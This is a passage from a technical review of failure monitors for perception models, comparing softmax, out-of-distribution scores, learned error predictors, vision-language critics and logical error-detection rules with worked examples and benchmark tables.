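| CIFAR-10 with image corruptions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

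Across the tests, no published method consistently beat softmax, either plain or averaged over dropout passes. The logit and distance scores did best mainly on images from outside the task altogether. Dropout helped a great deal on unseen species but did very badly at the new hospital, though with an older convolutional network its difference from plain softmax there was small (15.1% against 14.3%).

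Softmax performed best but was still unreliable. At the new hospital, its mean error rate was nearly 700 times the rate at familiar ones. Part of that increase came from the classifier itself making more errors, but the monitor was meant to detect those errors.

The networks in this study were small by current standards, but *VOLTA* (2026) reports the same trade-off from other work, where many methods that beat softmax at spotting novel images are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate score for a failure monitor should first show that it beats 64-bit softmax at detecting the model's errors.

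### OpenOOD: testing the scores on unseen classes

OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods and tests whether a score separates images of known classes from images of unseen ones. AUROC here therefore compares unseen with known classes, not errors with correct outputs. The results depend heavily on the dataset:

| Score | ImageNet, similar unseen classes | ImageNet, very different ones | CIFAR-10, similar unseen classes | CIFAR-10, very different ones |
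|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 | 0.785 |

ASH sets most of the network's last features to zero, adjusts the rest and then computes an energy score. It ranks first on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and last on CIFAR-10. It also lost much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Developers therefore can't expect the top-ranked method on one network to be the best on another.

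A harder version of the test counts corrupted photographs and drawings of known classes as normal. This lowered the AUROC of softmax on similar unseen classes from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods lost more than 0.1. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested newer methods in this setting and found that ASH was still the best of its kind.

Zhang and colleagues regard the drop as a defect, since a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. It is less clearly a defect for a failure monitor, because the classifier's accuracy on known classes fell from 76% to 54% when the altered images were included. The classifier therefore mislabelled almost half of the images that a perfect novelty detector would accept. Even the unaltered reference images contain labelling mistakes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* built a new test for 21 methods from ImageNet images whose official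 labels were wrong.

A score can also have a high AUROC without indicating what is unusual about an image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis, energy and other scores separated familiar images from unusual ones well but gave overlapping values to very different kinds of unusual image. An operator therefore can't tell from the score alone whether to clean the lens or land the drone.

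### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting novelty with distance or logit scores because an image from a new distribution can still have ordinary features and a label the model is sure of. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the model is unsure which known label fits, so both can miss such an image.

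They tested the limits of distance scores by giving a simple linear classifier the model's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor would not have both. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on unseen classes that resemble ImageNet's. They also limited the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that best separated the two groups. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.1 on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made the score worse on others. Logit scores separated familiar photographs containing several objects from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

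Common remedies also had problems. Training a network to be unsure about a set of unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only when the unknown objects in training resembled those in the test. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as unknowns recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters.

One possible reply is that the critics have misread the goal. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the field's usual definition, which counts only unseen classes as out-of-distribution, not known objects in new weather. This answers the complaint that detectors should not flag snow, but it doesn't answer the main argument, because most of the experiments used unseen classes.

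The case for ensembles is better. The uncertainty survey argues that a network's lack of knowledge should be greatest on unfamiliar inputs, which would make disagreement a natural sign of novelty. Li and colleagues reply that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects remain just as common. But they demonstrate this by refitting only a network's last layer, where enough data determine every weight. Their argument may not apply to ensembles of whole networks, which have more freedom and could agree on every cat and dog yet differ on aeroplanes. Still, FD-Shifts offers little support for ensembles. On unseen animal species, a convolutional network's mean error rate was 21.8% with dropout disagreement as the score and 17.5% with average entropy, the part of the total that is supposed to reflect ambiguity.

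Much of the critique matters less when the goal is to find errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. A photograph with several objects is familiar, but the classifier is more likely to get it wrong, so a low confidence score is appropriate. However, changing the definition of failure does not help the monitor find confident errors, such as when a model of cats and dogs labels an aeroplane "cat" with a score of 0.99. The claim that some of these errors are irreducible is still too strong, because the limits of a linear classifier do not apply to a score with curved boundaries.

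### Object detectors and the missing box

An object detector typically produces about a thousand candidate boxes per image, and the monitor can score only those that remain after confidence thresholding and the merging of duplicates. In the earlier example of eight boxes and ten objects, even a perfect box score would identify the two false detections but none of the four missed objects.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows how standard tests hide this. In the benchmark that earlier work relied on, detectors reported no boxes in up to 59% of one set of unfamiliar images. The published AUROC values for that set therefore describe only the remaining images, as few as about 41%. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images also contained people, a class the detectors knew, and the benchmark counted correct detections of them as errors.

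Montoya and colleagues removed such images by hand and counted how many unknown objects each method found with three detector designs. When the unknown objects resembled known classes, as a fox resembles a dog, the methods correctly identified about 14% of them. For the least similar objects, methods that used the logits found about 3%, and those that used only internal features found about 9%. AUROC hardly differed between similar and dissimilar objects. YOLOv8, one of the detectors, doesn't link its last features to individual boxes, so Montoya and colleagues could test only logit scores on it.

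Lowering the detector's threshold would give the monitor more boxes to examine, but some methods are not designed to find missed objects. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes the aim of one, VOS, as ensuring that every box the detector reports shows a known object. That is a reasonable goal for a monitor of false detections, but it needs careful testing. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out that the familiar and unfamiliar images in the usual benchmark come from different datasets, which leave recognisable traces in their images, and that a detector's confidence varies with the size and position of the box. A monitor may therefore do well by recognising the dataset or reacting to small boxes, without learning to recognise unfamiliar objects.

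### Large pre-trained models as input monitors

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compute a score for the whole image that does not depend on boxes. They use vision foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on very varied images. Such a network may have features that tell cats from dogs even if the perception model does not, and Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps.

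The foundation model first turns each of the perception model's training images into a list of features. A density model then learns which features are common. The best version uses a normalising flow, a network that transforms the features into a standard bell-shaped distribution so that their density is easy to calculate. Finally, the monitor raises an alarm when the features of a new camera image have a low density. The monitor needs no access to the perception model, but it must run another large network on every image.

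Keser and colleagues used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as the familiar images. The AUROC values for separating them from four kinds of unusual scene were:

| Monitor | Real road hazards | Inserted objects | Heavy synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a segmentation network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the same network | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
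| Nearest neighbour, same network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Swin-B network trained on ImageNet, with flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Foundation model Grounding DINO (Swin-B), with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two monitors have the same architecture, so the gap between them comes mainly from pre-training. Pre-training matters most for new objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ImageNet version accepted 53% of the scenes with inserted objects and the foundation model only 2%. The synthetic rain was easy to detect because it put drops on the lens, but in real rain the same foundation model accepted 35% of the scenes.

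On Indian street scenes, by contrast, this monitor rejected almost every image, so a car using it in India would get an alarm at almost every frame. Keser and colleagues therefore tested whether the score could rank the Indian images by difficulty. Their segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, had a mean IoU of 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the half that most resembled Cityscapes, and 49.4% on the quarter that most resembled it. The score carries some information about errors, but discarding three quarters of the images raised mean IoU by less than six percentage points. They compared this filter only with no filter, so it is unclear whether filtering by the segmentation network's own confidence would have done as well.

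Foundation models fine-tuned for a particular task increasingly do the perception themselves. In *Metacognitive Artificial Intelligence in Vision Foundation Models*, Rifat, Sayyed and colleagues (2025) warn that fine-tuning often worsens calibration and can weaken the ability to recognise novel inputs, because the model overfits to features that are useful for the new task. They suggest fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters. Where memory allows, a developer could also keep an unmodified copy of the model for the monitor.

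## Training a second model to predict errors

Softmax, energy and distance scores come from fixed formulas that take no account of the mistakes a particular perception model makes. A developer who has collected those mistakes can use them to train a second model, an error predictor, whose output then serves as the alarm score. The recipe has four steps:

1. Run the perception model on labelled data that it was not trained on, ideally from several environments.
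2. Compare each output with the label and mark it right or wrong, using the definition of failure fixed in advance.
3. Train the second model to predict this mark from the raw sensor data, the perception model's internal features, its outputs, or a mixture.
4. Freeze both models and the alarm threshold, and test them in environments that neither model has met.

A predictor that works from the raw image can raise an alarm before the perception model has finished, and the same design works with any perception model. However, it needs many training images to learn which visual properties cause errors. A predictor that works from the perception model's internal features is smaller and faster, but it can't use information the features leave out. The developer has to retrain either predictor whenever the perception model changes.

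### Depth errors on a forest drone

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a small drone flying between trees. The drone's software estimated depth from a single camera, and its planner then chose among 78 possible paths, each five metres long. For every training image, Daftry and colleagues calculated the share of paths that the software had correctly classed as clear or blocked. A stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, provided the correct answers, so nobody had to label images by hand.

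Daftry and colleagues' error predictor used two convolutional networks, one for the current image and one for the motion between frames. A linear model turned the combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1. They used 60,000 images from summer and winter, 10,000 of them for validation. They kept continuous sequences together when they split the data, which is stricter than a random split, but the validation images may still show the same forest as the training images.

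When the score passed 0.5, the drone moved for three seconds without turning, because rotation and glare were known to spoil the depth estimates. With this system, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene. That distance reflects the combined effect of the predictor and the manoeuvre. The test flights had no ground truth, so the share of errors the predictor caught could not be measured.

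Discarding the recorded images with the highest failure scores reduced the average depth error more than discarding those for which the depth software itself reported the highest uncertainty. The same held for two other depth estimators. One likely reason is that glare and fast rotation are visible in the image, so a predictor can learn to recognise them without any information about the software.

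Later work made the predictions more specific. *IVOA* (2019) went beyond the question of whether vision may fail at a given moment, and *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) predicted the probability of error for each region of the image, so that a planner could choose a route with fewer expected failures. It also addressed the shortage of examples. Robots seldom crash, so there is too little data to learn the probability of a crash directly from images. *Competence-Aware Path Planning* therefore splits the problem in two:

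p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | image) dφ,

where φ describes the predicted perception errors. Small depth errors are common, so a robot can gather enough of them to learn the second factor, and only the first factor needs examples of actual navigation failures.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) collects its examples of error in the deployment environment. In its tests, dropout and ensembles without calibration predicted almost no failures. Collecting errors on site is the most direct way to handle a new environment, but the robot needs a source of correct answers there, such as a second sensor, and must operate for a while before the predictor is useful. People can also supply the correct answers without labelling anything. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) compared a driving model's manoeuvres with those of human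 drivers and trained a predictor on the differences, so that a car could warn its driver early.

### Missed objects in driving video

A score for a whole image does not show which object the detector missed. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) therefore began by listing possible misses. A tracking program used earlier frames to predict where each car's box would be in the current frame. If the detector reported nothing there, they counted the box as a possible miss. They also included cars that the detector found in only one of the two stereo images.

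Many candidates are false, for example because the tracker has drifted off the car. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to pick out the real misses. Its inputs were 11 numbers per candidate, or 12 for tracking candidates, including the box's position and size, its overlap with neighbouring boxes and their confidence.

They trained the detectors, the tracker and the forest on images from a video game and tested them on KITTI, a collection of real street recordings. With the most accurate detector and the tracking candidates, the forest reached an average precision of 0.94. Treating every candidate as a real miss scored 0.87, so the forest added little. It added much more with the least accurate detector, raising the score from 0.65 to 0.87. The forest probably transferred from the game to real streets because its inputs describe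 the geometry of boxes and hardly depend on what a car looks like.

These scores leave out the worst misses, because a car that the detector never reports in any frame from either camera produces no candidate for the forest to classify. An average precision of 0.94 therefore does not mean that the system finds 94% of missed cars. Adding the cars it found raised the best detector's F1 from 0.84 to 0.88, which is a better indication of its overall value. Later monitors extend the comparison to different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a lidar.

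### Learned confidence

An accurate image classifier makes few mistakes for a second model to learn from. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong label with a graded target, the true class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

Suppose a classifier gives a drone image a probability of 0.6 for vehicle, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.05 for each of two other classes. Its softmax confidence is the highest of these, 0.6, whatever the image shows. The true class probability is 0.6 if the object is a vehicle and 0.3 if it is a pedestrian. If the true class probability is above 1/2, the classifier must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a true class probability below 1/K means the classifier must be wrong, because some other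 class has a higher probability. Between these limits, which are 0.25 and 0.5 for four classes, the classifier may be right or wrong.

Calculating the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class requires the correct label, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. A second network, ConfidNet, therefore estimates this probability. It has five layers and takes the classifier's features as input. Corbière and colleagues first froze the classifier and trained ConfidNet to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for ConfidNet, so the classifier's predictions did not change.

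The gains over softmax were consistent but mostly small. AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10, from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.844 to 0.850 on street scenes. The graded target worked somewhat better than a right-or-wrong label, presumably because it also records how close the classifier came to a mistake on images it classified correctly.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images, not on held-out images as the first step of the recipe advises. When they held out 10% of the training images for ConfidNet instead, the results were worse in five of six tests. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors fell from 0.57 to 0.33. The held-out set contained too few mistakes because it was small and the classifier was accurate. Held-out data helped only slightly, and only on CIFAR-100,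 where the classifier got 96% of its training images right but only 66% of the held-out ones. Using held-out data is therefore good advice only if the data contain enough failures. All six tests used familiar kinds of image, so they don't show whether errors on training images or on held-out images better prepare a predictor for a new environment.

A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve its estimates. This suggests that the examples or the features, rather than the network's depth, limit the estimates.

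Jaeger and colleagues included ConfidNet in FD-Shifts and concluded that it fails to generalise to harder datasets and shifted images, but their results are mixed. With a convolutional classifier, the mean error rate among accepted images at the new hospital was 13.2% with ConfidNet and 14.3% with softmax. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images the rates were almost equal, at 29.0% and 28.9%. On wildlife photographs from new sites, ConfidNet's rate was 14.4%, about twice softmax's 7.0%. It did almost as badly at familiar sites, so the shift can't be the main cause. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced confidence score that consistently beat softmax across its datasets.

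### The label-vector-pool detector

A 2026 design by Leiva and colleagues applies the recipe to the boxes of an object detector. They built it for the six newer weather detectors they tested on the mixed-weather drone images, using only each detector's own training data. For every reported box, the detector's last hidden layer produces a list of 1,024 numbers. Leiva and colleagues collected these lists for all training boxes of each class and divided them into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points and places a centre in each group. The three centres serve as prototypes of that class. Having several prototypes is useful because a vehicle can look very different from different angles. The prototypes of all classes form the label vector pool.

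With four classes, a detector has 12 prototypes. For a new box with features e, the monitor calculates the distance to each prototype μ:

‖e − μ₁‖, ‖e − μ₂‖, …, ‖e − μ₁₂‖.

A random forest turns the 12 distances into a probability that the box is wrong. Each combination of detector and class has its own forest, for 24 in all. During training, a box counted as wrong unless it overlapped a real object of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. A box labelled "vehicle" that lies far from the vehicle prototypes, or close to those of another class, will usually get a high probability of being wrong. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the forest can learn that a given distance matters for one class and not for another.

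Leiva and colleagues report alarm precision and catch rate for each detector, averaged over the four classes and the 15 test sets. The last column follows from the other two:

| Detector trained on | Alarm precision | Catch rate | False alarms per 100 wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weather | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Maple leaves | 0.85 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Rain | 0.74 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Fog | 0.72 | 0.24 | 9 |
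| Dust | 0.69 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Snow | 0.61 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.19 | 7 |

On average, the monitor flags about 19 of every 100 wrong boxes and misses 81. If those 19 make up 74% of the alarms, there are 19 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 26 alarms, and about seven are false. These counts are approximate because they combine averages from different test sets.

The monitor's alarms would be less precise in an environment where the perception model makes fewer errors. If the 100 wrong boxes come with 100 correct ones, seven false alarms are a false-alarm rate of 7%. In an environment where only one box in ten is wrong, 100 wrong boxes come with 900 correct ones. At the same rates, the monitor still catches 19 errors but raises 63 false alarms, so its precision falls to 0.23.

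The test was also simpler than real use. Before analysing the boxes, Leiva and colleagues used the true labels to remove every box that matched no real object, so the only errors left were real objects with a wrong label. A drone in a new place can't remove phantom objects this way, and Leiva and colleagues list detecting them automatically as future work. The test was hard in another respect, because the monitor had to find errors that had already passed a confidence threshold. The detectors reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7.

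The forests and a set of hand-designed cues, based on things like box size and street maps, flagged very different boxes. On one test set, the forests alone flagged 3,347 boxes, the cues alone flagged 4,921, and both flagged the same 405, or 4.7% of all flagged boxes. Using both would probably catch more errors, but would also discard more correct boxes. When Leiva and colleagues merged the two sets of flags before fusing all six detectors by abduction, the final F1 did not improve.

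### Why familiar errors are a poor guide to new ones

An error predictor learns how often outputs with certain features *z* were wrong in its training data. In a new environment, developers rely on an assumption:

Pr(wrong | z, new environment) ≈ Pr(wrong | z, familiar environment).

A new environment can break this assumption without producing any unusual features. Suppose snow covers a parked car and the detector labels it "nature". The box's features lie close to the nature prototypes and far from the vehicle ones. In the training data, almost every box with such distances showed a tree or a bush, so the forest gives this one a low probability of error. Training on more examples from the same summer streets would lower that probability further.

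A decision tree can also misjudge boxes with unusual features. It divides its inputs into ranges and gives everything in a range the same score. The outermost range has no limit, so a box far beyond any training example gets the same score as the most distant examples in the training data. If those happened to be correct, the tree predicts that the new box is correct too. A Mahalanobis score keeps rising with distance from the training data.

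The label-vector-pool forests are especially vulnerable to both problems, because each learned only from its own detector's training images, which show one kind of weather. Errors on training images may also be fewer and easier to spot than errors on new images, as with the classifiers of Guérin and colleagues. Retraining the forests on errors from several held-out kinds of weather would show how much of the low catch rate comes from the choice of training examples.

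### Vision-language models as critics

Large pre-trained models can help with the shortage of examples because they have general knowledge about the world and need no record of a particular system's mistakes. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to look for what they call semantic anomalies, in which familiar objects appear in a misleading context. For example, Tesla cars have reacted to traffic lights carried on a truck and to stop signs pictured on billboards. In the billboard case, the car brakes even though the object detector has arguably made no mistake in reporting a stop sign.

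Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, a separate object detector turned the camera image into a written list of objects and their surroundings. A language model, text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything in the list could cause unsafe behaviour. For comparison, they ran a Mahalanobis monitor and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain a trained detector is about a new image. They then repeated the comparison with the detector's own errors as the target:

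| Monitor | Catch rate, semantic anomalies | False-alarm rate | Catch rate, detector errors | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| SCOD | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The language model caught fewer than 42% of detector errors, the share that random alarms would catch at the same false-alarm rate. It did not receive the detector's boxes, so it could not compare them with anything. A monitor of this kind can complement, but not replace, one that detects perception errors.

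The 92% detection rate also needs some caution, because an anomaly counted as caught if the language model raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, whereas false alarms were counted for each observation. In the episodes with anomalies, the model's false-alarm rate was 12%. At two observations a second, if alarms at that rate were random and independent, they would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis monitor gave false alarms on 37% of the observations in the same episodes and still caught only 48% of the anomalies. But the language model's overall false-alarm rate of 22% amounts to about 26 false alarms a minute.

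Most of the language model's mistakes came from errors in the written description. In one case, the detector that produced the descriptions reported a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the catch rate rose to 100% and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

Vision-language models accept images directly, so they do not need a separate description. *Critic-V* (2024) pairs a model that answers questions about images with a critic that comments on its reasoning, and the first model uses the comments to revise its answer. According to Shakarian, the critic learned from deliberately degraded GPT-4o reasoning. This method supplies plenty of errors, but they may differ from those a model makes by itself, so the critic can have the same weakness as a forest trained on familiar mistakes. *Critic-V* also checks reasoning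 about images, not a detector's boxes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several language models on real driving edge cases, but its findings are qualitative.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-stage monitor that uses a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model first receives 2.5 seconds of video ending before the car's decisive action and predicts whether a careful driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 inappropriate actions (77%) and gave false alarms on 15 of 125 appropriate ones (12%). When the same model judged the whole video in one step, it caught 54% of inappropriate actions, with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

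In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it failed to react to a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous error. The median delay was 47 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels more than 900 metres. The monitor also needs footage of an action before it can assess it, so the present version is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to giving live warnings. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) limits its use of a slow language model by calling it only after a fast detector has raised an alarm. The 235 clips come from only 15 families of scenario, and half of the variant's 42 errors occurred in one family, which involved painted murals, so the rates could change considerably with new scenarios.

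A critic is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a perception model is wrong on 10% of images and a critic misjudges 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 2% of images. If the critic misjudges every image that the perception model gets wrong, both fail on 10%, and the critic catches none of the errors. Their mistakes can overlap when fog hides a pedestrian from both models or when the models were trained on similar data.

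A critic can also copy a mistake from the system it reviews. Adejumo and colleagues tested whether models would infer the right action from what the car did. On 72 clips, they compared predictions made from the early part of each clip with predictions made from the whole clip. Seeing the whole clip changed the Qwen models' number of correct predictions by three at most, but raised InternVL3.5's from 22 to 39, which suggests that InternVL3.5 was partly inferring the answer from the car's behaviour. A critic that does this will tend to approve whatever the car does. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the perception model's output until the critic has made its own prediction. They should also measure how many of the perception model's real errors the critic catches, counting misses and false detections separately.

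## Learning logical rules that flag a model's errors

An error detection rule gives a reason, which a person can check, for suspecting that a model's output is wrong. For example, a rule can flag a vehicle detection as a possible error if its box overlaps a pedestrian's box. A random forest can output a probability that a box is wrong, but it gives no such reason. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced these rules for a model that uses GPS tracks to classify how people are travelling. Later papers applied them to photographs and to the mixed-weather drone images.

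An error detection rule has the form

error(i, c, ω) ← (f_i(ω) = c) ∧ cue(ω).

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and", so model *i*'s label *c* for object ω is suspect if the model predicted *c* and the cue holds. Each class usually has one rule, which can list several cues joined by "or". Every rule requires a prediction, so no rule can flag an object that the model missed.

A correction rule has the same conditions as a detection rule but assigns a new label. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, illustrate both with a model that names a car's make and country of origin. If the model outputs "Toyota" and "US" for the same car, a detection rule rejects "Toyota", and a correction rule may replace it with "Dodge".

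An engineer supplies a list of candidate cues, and an algorithm learns from labelled examples which to use for each class. Some cues are based on expectations about the world. Xi and colleagues used speeds above a limit taken from the training data, and Ngu and colleagues used the colours inside a box and overlaps between pedestrians and vehicles. Other cues come from additional models, such as a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. A cue can also be a contradiction within the model's output, as with the Toyota, or a learned score that passes a threshold.

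### Choosing cues under a recall budget

Discarding suspect predictions always risks losing some that were right. DetRuleLearn, the algorithm of Xi and colleagues, limits this loss with a budget ε, the largest drop in recall that the developer will accept. For each class, it works as follows:

1. List the cues that could join the rule without the rule flagging more than ε × (number of real objects of the class) right predictions.
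2. Add the cue that brings the number of flagged errors highest.
3. Repeat until no remaining cue fits the budget.

Suppose a drone's detector reports 100 vehicles, of which 60 are right, in scenes with 120 real vehicles. Its precision is 0.60 and its recall 0.50. With ε = 0.05, the rule may flag at most six right predictions. The engineer offers three cues:

- **Overlap:** the box overlaps a pedestrian's box. This flags 20 predictions, 18 of them wrong.
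- **Size:** the box is much larger than the vehicles in training. This flags 20, 15 of them wrong.
- **Colour:** the box is mostly green. This flags nine, eight of them wrong.

DetRuleLearn takes the overlap cue first because it catches the most errors. By itself, the size cue flags 15 errors and five right predictions. Suppose the overlap cue has already flagged 12 of those errors and one of those right predictions. Adding size would then catch only three more errors. The colour cue flags none of the boxes that the overlap cue flagged and would catch eight more errors, so the algorithm adds colour. The rule now flags three right predictions. Size would add four more, and the total of seven would exceed the budget, so the algorithm stops.

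The size cue lost value because other cues had already flagged some of the errors it flags. This property is called submodularity, which means that a cue never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set within it. Twenty candidate cues can form more than a million sets, and for an arbitrary objective a developer might have to try them all. When the counts of flagged errors and flagged correct predictions are both submodular, as they are here, a greedy search has a proven approximation guarantee, and its running time grows at most with the square of the number of cues.

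A weakness of the objective is that, under a mild condition, the number of flagged errors divided by the number of predictions is only an upper limit on the gain in precision. The published steps never check whether the predictions a new cue flags are wrong more often than the model's predictions are on average, so with a large budget DetRuleLearn can add a cue that flags many correct predictions and hardly any new errors.

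### Optimising the alarm instead

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, dropped the budget and chose cues to maximise the F1 of the alarm, which is the harmonic mean of alarm precision and catch rate. If a rule flags B predictions, E of them wrong, and the model made W wrong predictions in all, then

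alarm F1 = 2E ÷ (B + W).

B and E are both submodular, so a greedy method for ratios of such functions applies. At each step, it adds the cue that raises the fewest extra flags per extra error caught, and it returns the best of the sets it built. The open-source Python package PyEDCR, available on PyPI, implements this version.

In the vehicle example, this method would use all three cues:

| Cues in the rule | Wrong boxes flagged | Right boxes flagged | Detector precision | Detector recall | Detector F1 | Alarm F1 |
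|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – |
| Overlap | 18 | 2 | 0.725 | 0.483 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Overlap, colour | 26 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Overlap, colour, size | 29 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Adding the size cue improves the alarm slightly but lowers the detector's own F1 if flagged boxes are deleted. Deleting a group of predictions raises the detector's F1 only if the fraction that are correct is below half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.60, that limit is 0.30, but four of the seven extra boxes that the size cue flags are correct, a fraction of 0.57. A developer who deletes every flagged box should therefore leave the size cue out, while one who sends flagged boxes to a human reviewer might keep it.

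*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same choice with real data. The system turns written problems into equations and passes suspect ones to a more powerful model. With only the cues about equation complexity, alarm precision was 0.76, the catch rate was 0.60, and the system passed on 20% of the problems. With all three groups of cues, alarm precision fell to 0.49, the catch rate rose to 0.75, and the system passed on 38%. Overall accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.7%, so the only harm from the extra false alarms was that the system called the more powerful model nearly twice as often.

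### What a rule does to precision and recall

Shakarian and colleagues derive exact formulas for the effect of discarding every prediction for which a cue holds. For a given model and class,

change in precision = K × (error rate under the cue − overall error rate),

where K is the odds that the cue holds, meaning the share of predictions with the cue divided by the share without it. The overlap cue holds for 20 of 100 predictions, so K = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Its error rate is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9, and the overall error rate is 0.4. Precision therefore rises by 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.125, from 0.60 to 0.725. Counting gives the same answer, since 58 of the remaining 80 predictions are right.

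The formula is an identity, so it holds without assuming that the cue is independent of anything. It implies that precision rises exactly when the error rate under the cue exceeds the overall error rate. If half the predictions a cue flags are wrong, the cue raises precision for a detector that is wrong on 40% of its predictions and lowers it for one that is wrong on 60%.

The loss in recall is

(share right under the cue) × (share of predictions with the cue) × (recall ÷ precision).

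For the overlap cue, recall falls by 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.50 ÷ 0.60) = 0.017, from 0.50 to 0.483. The detector now finds 58 of the 120 vehicles instead of 60.

Another result helps developers who have collected many of a model's errors but few of its correct predictions. If discarding the predictions that a cue flags does not lower precision, the cue must hold for at least as large a share of the errors as of all predictions. The share among errors is therefore an upper limit on the share of all predictions that the rule will discard. For example, the overlap cue holds for 45% of the errors and 20% of all predictions.

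### Do some cues work everywhere?

The drone now flies somewhere new, and the detector's overall error rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The overlap cue still flags 20 of every 100 predictions, but only 13 of those 20 are wrong, perhaps because people here often stand close to parked cars. The error rate among flagged predictions is 0.65, so discarding them changes precision by 0.25 × (0.65 − 0.70) = −0.0125, from 0.30 to 0.2875. The detector's output gets slightly worse even though nearly two thirds of the discarded boxes were wrong.

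Shakarian and colleagues call a cue "error detecting" if predictions are right no more often than usual when the cue holds. They call it "distribution invariant" over a set of environments if it is error detecting in every one. They accept that this requirement may look too strong for most cues to meet, but argue that contradictions between classes clearly meet it, and give the sensor's configuration as another example.

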